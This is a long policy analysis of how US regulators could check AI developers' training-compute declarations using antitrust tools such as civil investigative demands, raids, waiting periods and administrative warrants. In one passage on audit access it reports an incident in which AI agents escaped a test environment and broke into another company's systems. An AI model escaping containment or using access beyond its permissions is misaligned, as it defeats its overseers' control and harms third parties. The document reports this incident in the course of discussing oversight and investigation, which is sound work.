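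The more serious penalty came at trial in the case brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*. Donato told the jury it could assume the deleted chats would have hurt Google, which lawyers call an adverse inference. The jury found for Epic in December 2023, but nobody can say how much the instruction contributed, since jurors also heard weeks of other evidence. In an order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) repeated the finding that Google had willfully failed to preserve the chats.

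The Justice Department was less successful when it asked for an adverse inference in the search case. Judge Mehta found that Google had a long-standing practice of deleting chats, according to PYMNTS, but he imposed no sanction. He did not need the inference to rule in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly. He did warn that companies that rely on their employees to preserve evidence do so at their own risk.

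In the advertising technology case, the department argued that Google had steered sensitive discussions into chats because the system would delete them. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* collects the filings. Judge Leonie Brinkema also found against Google on the other evidence in 2025, so she too did not need to draw an adverse inference from the deleted chats. She wrote that Google's conduct might well deserve sanctions.

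Mehta and Brinkema did not need to penalize Google for the deleted messages because the surviving evidence was strong enough. The threat of a penalty is still a rather weak deterrent. Deleted messages matter most when the other evidence is thin, and in such a case the government may also struggle to prove that the deletion was deliberate. Under the federal court rules, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic messages were unfavorable to the party that lost them only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them.

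In January 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department changed their standard preservation letters and document requests to cover chat services and disappearing messages explicitly. Companies can no longer say that the letters didn't mention these messages, but a letter cannot recover anything a company deleted before receiving it. An AI developer whose system routinely erased training logs after a week might not have broken any rule, unless a law already required it to keep them.

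### What surprise adds

Competition authorities justify dawn raids largely by the risk that a company with notice will destroy evidence. They mostly cite individual cases to show that this risk is real. No authority seems to have published a systematic comparison of what raids and written requests produce. A fair comparison would be hard to make because authorities tend to raid companies they already strongly suspect, so raids would turn up more incriminating documents even if surprise made no difference. The best test would be to send a company a written request, raid it after it had answered, and count the relevant documents missing from its answer. Companies would reasonably object to being searched for the sake of a study.

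Individual cases do show that people sometimes destroy evidence when they hear of an investigation. When FBI agents searched Denso's Michigan office in February 2010, a manager at the parent company heard about it and deleted emails and files. He later pleaded guilty to obstruction and agreed to serve about a year in a US prison. The agents had surprised the Michigan office, but the news reached other people who held evidence before investigators did.

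Employees can delete evidence even during a raid. When the European Commission raided International Flavors & Fragrances in March 2023, a senior employee who knew about the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. The Commission noticed the deletion, recovered the messages, and fined the company €15.9 million in 2024. If the employee had learned of the investigation from a letter, he would have had weeks to delete the messages, and no inspectors would have been there to examine his phone.

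Raids may also uncover records that a company would overlook or prefer not to list. During a British raid in 2018 on the European arm of Fender, the guitar maker, a senior employee hid several notebooks. The company eventually produced them and paid a £25,000 fine. Handwritten notes do not appear in an email search, so a written request would have turned them up only if someone had disclosed them.

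The European Commission has even raided companies it did not suspect of wrongdoing. In January 2008 it opened an inquiry into the whole pharmaceutical industry with unannounced inspections, explaining that companies could easily withhold, conceal or destroy information about patents and legal settlements. The Commission was unusually direct in saying that it did not trust written questions to obtain that kind of record. But it wanted to carry out the raids, and it was predicting what companies might do.

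A surprise search would have helped more in one of the two American cases than in the other. If agents could have searched KKR's offices in the spring of 2022, they would probably have found the original reports, and perhaps the emails about editing them, within days. The department instead spent well over a year drawing out admissions, but it eventually got the documents because KKR had kept them.

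A raid would have preserved few of the Google chats that were set to be deleted, because inspectors could have copied only about one day's worth. They might have learned about the deletion policy sooner, but they could also have learned about it from an engineer's testimony. The system deleted messages every day in the ordinary course of business, so only a duty to keep them could have prevented the loss.

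Even an authority that can carry out raids relies on what companies choose to submit. In October 2026 the European Commission escalated a case against KKR over its $23.7 billion purchase of NetCo, an Italian telecommunications network. The Commission had approved the deal two years earlier. According to Law360's *EU Says PE Firm KKR May Have Misled Merger Review*, it now suspects that KKR gave it incorrect or misleading information during the merger review.

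## What US authorities can already ask about training compute

No US law in force in December 2026 appears to require a developer to report how much compute it used to train a model. A federal order required this for about a year, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Several authorities could still demand records of training compute, but each would need a reason related to its own work, such as a suspected monopoly or illegal export.

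### What the FTC has asked AI companies

The FTC's best-known demand to an AI developer came from a consumer protection investigation. In July 2023 the Washington Post published a 20-page civil investigative demand (CID) that the agency had sent to OpenAI. The FTC wanted to know where OpenAI got its training data, how it tested its models, and what it did when they made false statements about real people. It does not appear to have asked how many chips OpenAI used, and the size of a training run has little to do with whether a chatbot defames someone.

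In January 2024 the FTC sent special report orders to two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and to the cloud companies that had invested in them, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. It asked about the terms of the investments and about competition for the inputs developers need, including computing power. In a report published almost a year later, FTC staff found that the developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, and that the deals could give the cloud companies sensitive technical information about the developers. The report has no figures for the compute behind any particular model. But the FTC got answers from both sides of each deal, and it could question both about chip-hours in the same way.

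Such a study would need a purpose within the FTC's remit, such as finding out whether a shortage of chips protects the largest developers from competition. The FTC would also want to question fewer than ten companies, because the Paperwork Reduction Act generally requires an agency to get clearance from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more companies in a general study. Few companies train frontier models, so this limit is not much of an obstacle.

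The FTC came closest to asking about training compute in its antitrust investigation of Microsoft, which began in late 2024. Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that the agency had demanded data going back to 2016, including the cost of training AI models. The FTC was also asking about Microsoft's data centers and its difficulty finding enough computing power for its customers.

An investigator can turn a training cost into a rough compute figure. Suppose a company spent $140 million renting H100s for one training run, at $2 per chip-hour. That would buy 70 million chip-hours, or about 10^26 operations at 40% utilization. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, especially if the company owns its chips and has some choice in how it spreads their cost over the years.

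The Justice Department might investigate the same question through the chip supplier. In 2024 the two agencies reportedly agreed that the department would handle any investigation of Nvidia, while the FTC would handle Microsoft and OpenAI. In a case about chip sales, the department could send Nvidia a CID for records showing how many accelerators each developer had bought.

None of this would help much if an agency suspected only that a developer had understated its compute to another regulator. Under the *Morton Salt* test, the inquiry has to be within the agency's own authority. The FTC could perhaps argue that a false public statement about compute had deceived customers, but it would have to explain why the statement mattered to them.

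### The reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. The order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, safety test results and how they protected the model's weights, the numerical values it learns in training.

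Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, roughly six times the cluster Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days. The order therefore gave the government some information about who could carry out an undeclared run, as well as about declared runs.

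In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed turning these duties into quarterly reports and giving developers 30 days to answer follow-up questions. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The department published very little about the reports it received, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reports were accurate or whether anyone checked them.

Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant mainly to secure supplies for national defense. Its unusually broad investigative power lets the president require reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect a company's records, premises and property. Refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. Under *Barlow's*, a company could probably still insist that inspectors get a warrant.

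A president could revive the reporting duty by executive order, without Congress passing an AI law. But most of the Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and critics argued that Biden had used it well beyond its purpose. The next president could also cancel the duty as quickly as Trump did.

### Export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the limits on selling advanced chips abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require and inspect records, issue subpoenas, take testimony, and check how a foreign buyer is using a product. Like the antitrust agencies, it needs a federal court to enforce a subpoena. Its agents can also carry out search warrants and make arrests.

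Exporters must keep their records for five years. Once BIS has asked for a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without written permission. This would be a useful rule for training logs, but it covers only records of transactions under the export rules. An American developer that buys chips in Texas and trains a model there may never make an export that BIS has reason to examine.

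BIS has more leverage over foreign data centers. It can attach conditions to an export license, including reports on who uses the chips, and refuse further licenses if the buyer does not comply. Under a policy it announced in 2022, if a foreign government blocks an inspection, BIS can place the company it wanted to inspect on a warning list after 60 days. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List, which cuts off most US technology. Like a merging company, the buyer needs something from the US government, so BIS does not have to rely on forced entry.

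A violation of the export rules can bring a civil fine of more than $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

BIS has twice come close to regulating training compute itself. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models, but it does not appear to have adopted the rule. In January 2025, BIS issued export controls on the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Four months later, it said it would rescind the controls and not enforce them in the meantime.

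### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release such a model, and must tell the state's emergency services office about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

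SB 53 does not require developers to report their training compute, although that number determines whether the law applies to them. A developer that puts its total at 9 × 10^25 operations can treat itself as exempt without filing anything. California's attorney general can subpoena business records in an investigation, and could probably use that power to check the figure. But the office would first need a reason to investigate that developer, and SB 53 does not provide for a list of large clusters to start from.

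New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has already opened registration for large developers, which will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits are about safety practices, although an auditor might ask for compute records to make sure that a developer had included all its covered models. They would miss a developer that denied being covered, because it would not hire an auditor.

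### Voluntary access and the White House Accord

The Trump administration has mostly relied on agreements with AI companies. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that in May 2026 the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing center examine early versions of their models. Testing can reveal a lot about a model's abilities, but testers cannot work out from its answers how much compute went into training it.

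An executive order of June 2 led to a broader voluntary framework for federal review of frontier systems. The administration had not published the framework by September, when a group of advocates asked the president to release it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Without the text, the public has no way to know whether companies are giving the government compute figures under the framework.

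On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) counts four layers of controls and mentions possible federal legislation later. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes part of the bargain as companies policing themselves. None of these accounts mentions training compute.

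Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could still cover compute records. Although the promises are voluntary, they may have a little legal force, because the FTC has long treated a company's broken public promises as a deceptive practice. It could send a CID to find out whether a company had kept its word, although an administration that negotiated the accord might not want it to.

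### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, would replace much of this arrangement with federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with two more sponsors from each party. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and receive the reports.

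The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would therefore exceed the threshold. Counting later training closes a loophole, but the bill does not clearly settle whether a company that modifies another company's model counts as a frontier developer. For example, if a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses 2 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the total exceeds the threshold, even though the company performed less than a fifth of the operations and may not know the original figure. The bill also has no method for counting operations and no rule on failed experiments.

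Larger developers would have more duties, depending on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending | Outside examination | Main reports to federal officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | None | Safety incidents, and unredacted copies of any public reports it has redacted |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Annual audit | Also the audit report, ownership details and regular summaries of internal risks |
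| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also a licensed verification organization | Also assessments at least every six months, with supporting materials on request |

A large developer would have to give its auditor access to all the records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and a very large developer would have to give its verification organization the same access. The penalty for refusing could reach $1 million a day, about 19 times the maximum daily penalty for breaking the merger notification rules. But an audit concerns the developer's safety framework, so the developer could argue that compute logs are irrelevant. The auditor could reasonably reply that the framework has to apply to every frontier model, and that nobody can check this without knowing which models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

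Developers could also require auditors to read files on the premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. That would protect trade secrets, but auditors would struggle to compare this year's logs with last year's.

#### What the government itself could demand

The bill gives the government no subpoena power, as its critics complain, and none of its nine sections lets an official take testimony or inspect a building. Critics also say the bill gives the government no power to demand documents. That is largely right, but it overlooks some provisions that apply to very large developers.

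The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask for a verification organization's full report and the materials supporting it, which the developer and the organization would have to keep for at least five years. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment, for example to validate an earlier finding. Officials could ask to see training logs that the organization had relied on, but they could not demand logs from the developer that no assessor had used.

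The Under Secretary could probably also obtain compute figures by regulation. After each assessment, a very large developer would have to file a report containing "such additional information as the Under Secretary may require". A rule could require the report to include the compute used for each model, and a material misrepresentation or omission would then carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Developers might challenge the rule, as the Chamber of Commerce challenged the FTC's longer merger form. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the rulemaking power as "narrow", which would help their challenge.

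These provisions would cover perhaps a handful of companies, all already well known. They would do little about a developer that denied having trained a frontier model, because it would have no auditor and would not have to register. Even a developer that admitted crossing the threshold could go unnoticed if it was below the spending tests, kept its model for internal use and had no serious incident, because the bill requires the smallest tier to publish a report only when it releases a model.

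Without a civil demand, the Attorney General might have to sue such a developer before seeing its records, as the Antitrust Division sometimes had to do before 1962. Spending records could at least help investigators decide where to look. By the same rough estimate as before, $1 billion would pay for about seven runs of 10^26 operations on rented H100s. If a company had spent that much on AI development and claimed never to have crossed the threshold, the claim could be true, since the company also has to pay researchers and buy data. It would still be worth questioning, but the bill doesn't give anyone at the Commerce Department the power to compel an answer.

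The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobedience. This power is much stronger than any the antitrust agencies can use by themselves, but the Secretary could not use it merely because a developer had refused to explain its compute figures.

#### A threshold that can only rise

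The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. The sponsors are reasonably concerned about catching too many companies, since chips get cheaper and developers whose models pose little risk will eventually be able to afford a run of 10^26 operations. But training methods also improve, so developers can build a model of a given ability with less compute. Although the bill requires the Under Secretary to consider these improvements when setting the threshold, Congress would have to change the law if they led to dangerous models at 5 × 10^25. A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stop just below it, or to say that they did.

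#### State laws and the bill's prospects

The bill would stop states from enforcing their own rules on safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports by AI developers. Trahan's office says it is aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. States could keep their generally applicable laws, so California's attorney general could still subpoena a developer in an ordinary fraud case, but could no longer use most of SB 53 as grounds for a subpoena. State attorneys general could instead opt in to receive some of the federal reports and sue over violations of the federal law.

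The bill would protect employees less than SB 53, which shields some whistleblowers from retaliation. An engineer could report a safety incident confidentially through the channel the bill would create for the public, but nothing in the text prevents the employer from firing the engineer afterwards.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is not law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on July 23 and lists no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. It also mentions a measure on transparency, incident reports and outside audits that sounds like the FRONTIER Act, so the bill may have advanced further than LegiScan's record suggests. There is no sign that the House had voted on it by early December.

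### Who can ask, and on what trigger

| Who can ask | What triggers the power | Could it reach compute records? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, by CID or subpoena | An investigation of unfair competition or deception | Yes, if relevant to the investigation | Court order, then contempt |
| FTC, by special report order | A study or investigation within its remit, with no suspicion needed | Yes, if tied to the study | Daily penalty of several hundred dollars, or a court order |
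| Justice Department, by antitrust CID | A possible antitrust violation or a proposed merger | Yes, if relevant, including from chip suppliers and cloud providers | Court order, then contempt |
| Commerce Department, under export law | Exports or transfers of controlled chips or technology | Sometimes, mainly for foreign data centers | Court order, loss of licenses, large fines, prison for willful violations |
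| The president, under the Defense Production Act | A new order linked to national defense, while the power is in force | Yes, as in the 2023 order | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison |
| State officials, under frontier AI laws | A developer above the law's thresholds | Not routinely, though a state subpoena might | Up to $1 million per violation in California, or for a first violation in New York |
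| Outside auditors, under the White House Accord | The company's consent | Only if the company agrees | None in the accord itself |
| Auditors and Commerce officials, if the FRONTIER Act passes | A developer above 10^26 operations and the bill's spending tests | Probably for auditors, but mostly indirectly for officials | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

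## Choosing antitrust tools for a compute verification regime

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, Congress requires developers to declare every training run above 10^25 operations, with heavier duties, such as outside audits, above 10^26. A developer declares a run of 9 × 10^25 operations. Purchase records show that it used 40,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, for 75 days. The regulator has to decide which of the antitrust agencies' tools would help it check whether the declaration is accurate.

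### A declaration just below the threshold

At peak speed for 75 days, the cluster would perform 2.59 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilization, the total would be 1.04 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The declared figure implies utilization of about 35%, and the run crosses the threshold at 38.6%. All of these percentages are ordinary for a language model, so the regulator has a reason to ask questions but no evidence that the developer lied.

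The developer could have an honest explanation, because hardware fails often in a cluster this large. If the chips ran at 40% utilization while they were working but were idle for ten of the 75 days, average utilization would be about 35%.

The throughput logs, which record how fast the training went, could settle the question. Suppose the model has 500 billion active parameters. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the developer's figure of 9 × 10^25 operations implies 30 trillion training tokens, and 1.04 × 10^26 implies about 34.6 trillion. If the software adjusts the model's parameters after every 16 million tokens, which counts as one step, the developer's figure requires about 1.88 million steps and the higher figure 2.16 million. The average step, including interruptions, would have taken 3.5 seconds or 3.0 seconds, respectively. Training software normally numbers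 its steps, so the regulator may need little more than the last step number, the tokens per step and the size of the model.

Electricity bills are much less precise. If each accelerator draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the cluster draws 56 megawatts and uses about 101,000 megawatt-hours over the run. A bill near that amount would confirm that the site ran something of roughly this scale. But if half of the power draw stays constant and the other half rises with utilization, the difference between 35% and 40% utilization changes the bill by only about 7%. An error of 0.1 kilowatts in the assumed 1.4 would hide that difference. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists predicting a training job's utilization and power draw among the field's open research problems.

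In a variant of this case, the logs confirm 35% utilization and 9 × 10^25 operations for the first run, but a month later the developer fine-tuned the model on 20,000 of the chips for 20 days and left this out of its declaration. At 35% utilization, the fine-tuning adds 1.2 × 10^25 operations and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. Even at 29%, it would push the total over the threshold. Every log from the first run would be genuine, so a regulator that checked only that run would find nothing wrong.

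### What each tool would contribute

Nobody has used these tools to check a compute figure, so the speeds and weaknesses in the table are inferences from how the tools have worked in antitrust.

| Tool | New law needed | Suspicion required | Warning to the developer | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special report order | Power to survey developers about compute | None | Yes | One to three months | The developer works out its own answer |
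| CID to the developer | Power to investigate compute declarations | None, if the records are relevant | Yes | About two months, or years if it goes to court | The developer can edit or delete logs first |
| CID to its cloud provider | The same power, extended to third parties | None, if the records are relevant | Probably, because the provider may tell its customer | Weeks | Shows chip-hours but not utilization |
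| Hold on the model, like a second request | Power to stop the developer from using or releasing the model until it answers | None, if all large runs are covered | Yes | As fast as the developer can answer | Misses developers that say the law does not cover them |
| Access order | Power to examine the files of a developer under investigation | An open investigation | Yes | Weeks or months | The developer has time to prepare its files |
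| Technical committee | A duty that a court can enforce | A violation that the developer has settled or lost in court | Yes | Months to set up, then continuous | Usually arrives after the disputed run |
| Administrative warrant | A right to enter data centers | A neutral selection plan, or some specific evidence | None needed | Days | Inspectors may not understand what they find |
| Criminal warrant | None, if the developer made its declaration to a federal agency | Probable cause of a crime | None | A day to search, but perhaps months to build the case | An unusual utilization figure is not probable cause |

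A special report order is a good way to start. If eight other large developers report utilization between 38% and 45% on similar chips, a figure of 35% stands out. It might still be true, since a developer with less experience may run its cluster badly.

The cloud provider's billing records would show about 72 million chip-hours for the main run. They would be most useful in the fine-tuning variant, where they would show another 9.6 million chip-hours that the developer had not mentioned. But the provider may be unable to read the throughput logs. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data so that the provider cannot see it, even during processing.

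Lu also thinks the Constitution treats the two kinds of record differently. The government can probably require a provider to report how much computing power a customer used and for how long, because people have less privacy in records that a business keeps about them. If the government made the provider search a customer's encrypted files, the provider could count as a government agent and the Fourth Amendment would apply. An order to write decryption tools might also violate the First Amendment, since courts have treated code as speech. Some of this is contested. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encrypting a file doesn't by itself create a right to privacy, any more than translating it into another language would. But a regulator can avoid this dispute by asking the provider for chip-hours and the developer for the logs.

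The CID to the developer is therefore the most important demand in the main case, but the developer holds the only full copy of the evidence. An access order or technical committee could add a physical test. Developers save copies of a model during training in case the hardware fails. Experts could restart training from one of these copies, using the original code and cluster, and time the steps for an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $80,000. If a step took 2.6 seconds, the developer would have to point to long interruptions to explain an average of 3.5 seconds. Baker and colleagues discuss verifying a training job by rerunning parts of it, but warn that researchers still need better ways to detect code and data designed to fool such a test.

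The terms of access limit what an investigator can find. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. An investigator working under those terms might never learn about the fine-tuning run, because nobody would have thought to ask about it in advance. A court-backed access order would at least let the regulator ask follow-up questions.

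An administrative warrant would let inspectors arrive before the developer could alter its logs. The regulator could get one by picking developers at random from all those that declared between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. It should not use an administrative warrant once its real aim is to find evidence of a crime. In May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to let immigration officials use an administrative warrant in place of a criminal one for a workplace raid, according to Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant*. If the regulator already had a message from a manager telling engineers to keep the reported total under 10^26, it should take the message to prosecutors, who might then have enough evidence for a criminal warrant.

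For the developer in this case, the best order is probably to collect the provider's billing records, then demand the step logs, and ask for a timed rerun only if the records and logs are inconsistent. Without the manager's message or an engineer willing to talk, prosecutors would have very little evidence to show a judge.

### A short model demand

The demand to the developer could fit on a page:

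> This demand concerns the training run you declared on June 1 at 9 × 10^25 operations, and any later training of the same model. By July 1, send (1) the calculation behind the declared figure, including the number of accelerators, the number format and the utilization; (2) the number, start time and token count of every training step, and the start, end and cause of every interruption; (3) the model's active parameters, and the operations you count for each token; (4) the original monitoring records for ten days, which we will choose after we receive item 2; (5) a list of every job that started from any saved copy of this model, whatever its purpose and whoever ran it, with the chip-hours it used; and (6) the name of every company that supplied computing power for these jobs. Do not send model weights, training data or source code. Keep all records of these jobs, and switch off any automatic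 deletion, until we tell you in writing that we have finished. The person who gathered the records must swear that the answer is complete and explain how they searched.

The log in the second item would fit easily on a laptop, even with one line for each of two million steps. The developer has to commit to that log before it learns which ten days the regulator will check against the original records. The fifth item covers the missing fine-tuning run and jobs the developer regards as failed experiments, so that the regulator can decide whether those jobs count.

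None of this works if the logs are gone. One solution would be for the law to assume 40% utilization whenever a developer cannot produce its throughput logs. The developer in this case would be over the threshold unless it could prove otherwise, which would give it a reason to keep its records. This would be harsh on a developer that lost its logs by accident, so the rule would have to specify in advance which logs to keep and for how long.

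### A waiting period for AI training

A compute regulator could copy the merger system more directly by making developers wait. The 2025 proposal *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would require American companies to notify the government of frontier training runs and large data centers, which closely resembles merger notification. The government should halt a run if the developer fails to give notice.

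A more recent proposal would limit how a developer uses a model after training it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), an essay by the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, sets out five principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI systems that help to build their successors. A developer that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.

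Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter post *AI* that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The delay could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026).

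The delay in a second request is meant to get answers, whereas Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow AI development and, as described, would run out even if the developer had answered nothing. A developer that finished training on March 1 and had to wait 60 days could start using the model on April 30 even if the regulator was still waiting for the logs. To create the same pressure as a second request, Congress would have to start the 60 days only when the developer had handed over a complete compute record.

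Starting the review clock only when a developer hands over the required records would give it a powerful incentive to comply. Parekh reports that Amodei considers even six weeks a lot in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But an honest developer could also lose its lead if the regulator asked vague questions, so the law should list the records that start the clock and not let staff add to the list.

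The law would also have to define the event that starts the clock. Each obvious candidate has a loophole, though these loopholes are inferred rather than observed.

| Event that starts the clock | How an outsider would know | Who could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer plans a run above the threshold | From the developer's notice | A developer that plans a smaller run and then extends it |
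| The run passes 10^26 operations | From the throughput logs | A developer that understates utilization or splits the run |
| Training ends | From the developer | A developer that never declares training finished, or uses a copy saved before the end |
| Staff first use the model for research | From internal logs or an employee | A developer that describes the research as safety work |
| The developer releases the model | From public announcements | A developer that keeps the model for its own use |

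A merger is easier to police than a developer's internal use of a new model. A merger has at least two parties, a contract and a closing date, and customers and competitors usually hear about it. A developer can start using a new model for research without anyone outside the company noticing.

Amodei's trigger also depends on capability rather than compute, so someone has to decide whether a model is *significantly* better than the last one. A company that made ten small improvements could say that none of them qualified. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, an article for the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, Lifland (2026) estimates that with a 60 to 90 day wait from January 2027, the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland assumes that the rule would cover every incremental improvement, and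 calls this assumption generous. If developers could exempt the small ones, the delay would presumably be shorter.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simpler test based on age, under which companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, for example, nine months earlier. This avoids measuring capability, but outsiders still have to be able to verify when training ended. Auditors would also have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which the group thinks is feasible with some practice.

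The developer that declared 9 × 10^25 operations could escape any hold that began at 10^26, because its declared total is below the threshold. Merger law reduces this problem by requiring notice of far more deals than the agencies investigate. A compute law could similarly apply the hold to every run above, say, 5 × 10^25 operations and release most developers once they filed a short record. According to Parekh, Amodei's proposal would cover only companies at or near the frontier. That would limit the burden, but the regulator would have to determine which companies are near the frontier.

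### Could AI data centers count as closely regulated?

If courts treated AI data centers as a closely regulated industry, Congress could authorize inspections without a warrant. No court appears to have decided the question.

The argument in favor begins with danger, which the Supreme Court stressed when it allowed warrantless inspections of gun dealers and mines. Supporters of AI regulation could say that a model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon is more dangerous than a mine. Lower courts have also accepted industries that seem far less dangerous as closely regulated. In *Phillip Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (Owens, 2021), a federal appeals court did so for California's massage businesses.

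Lobster fishing provides a closer comparison for electronic monitoring. Since 2023, Maine has required lobster boats to carry GPS trackers, which operate even when the owner uses the boat for personal trips. Frank Thompson, a lobsterman, sued. A district court dismissed the case because it considered his industry closely regulated, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2025, according to *Petition for certiorari filed to challenge unconstitutional GPS surveillance* by Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents him. A power meter on a training cluster does not seem much more intrusive than tracking a lobster boat around the clock without a warrant.

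In March 2026, Thompson asked the Supreme Court to take the case (U.S. Supreme Court's *Frank Thompson, Petitioner v. Carl Wilson, Commissioner, Maine Department of Marine Resources* (2026)). Landmark Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for limited government, filed a supporting brief. The foundation argues that the Court has stressed history in some cases and the extent of regulation in others, and that lower courts could now find almost any industry closely regulated. It also warns that regular searches can be used to justify more searches.

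The argument against is currently stronger. In a challenge to Kansas's inspections of dog kennels, an appeals court considered four factors, according to animallaw.info's summary: the history of warrantless inspections, the extent of the regulation, whether other places have similar rules, and the threat to the public. A federal court in Kansas then decided that 34 years of regulation was too short and noted that only nine other states had similar inspections, according to the site's summary of that ruling.

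For AI data centers, the first three factors would weigh against the government. The federal reporting duty lasted only about a year, and the state laws on frontier AI do not rely on warrantless inspections. Only the threat to the public favors the government, and that depends on how the law defines the industry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that more than 80% of data center power goes to uses other than AI. Storing hospital records and streaming films are not inherently dangerous, so a law covering all data centers would look much like the hotel ordinance that the Court struck down in *Patel*. A law limited to clusters that can train a frontier model would have a better chance of being upheld.

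The government would also have to show that it could not manage with a warrant. Unlike a junkyard with stolen parts, a developer can't move 40,000 accelerators overnight. It could delete its logs in minutes, but an inspector with an *ex parte* warrant would arrive just as unexpectedly as one without.

Even a closely regulated business can successfully challenge an inspection law that gives officers too much discretion. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* reports that a court recently struck down such a law for cannabis businesses. A compute regulator would do better to accept the need for an administrative warrant than to rely on an exception to the warrant requirement that courts might refuse to apply.

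### Inspecting a data center

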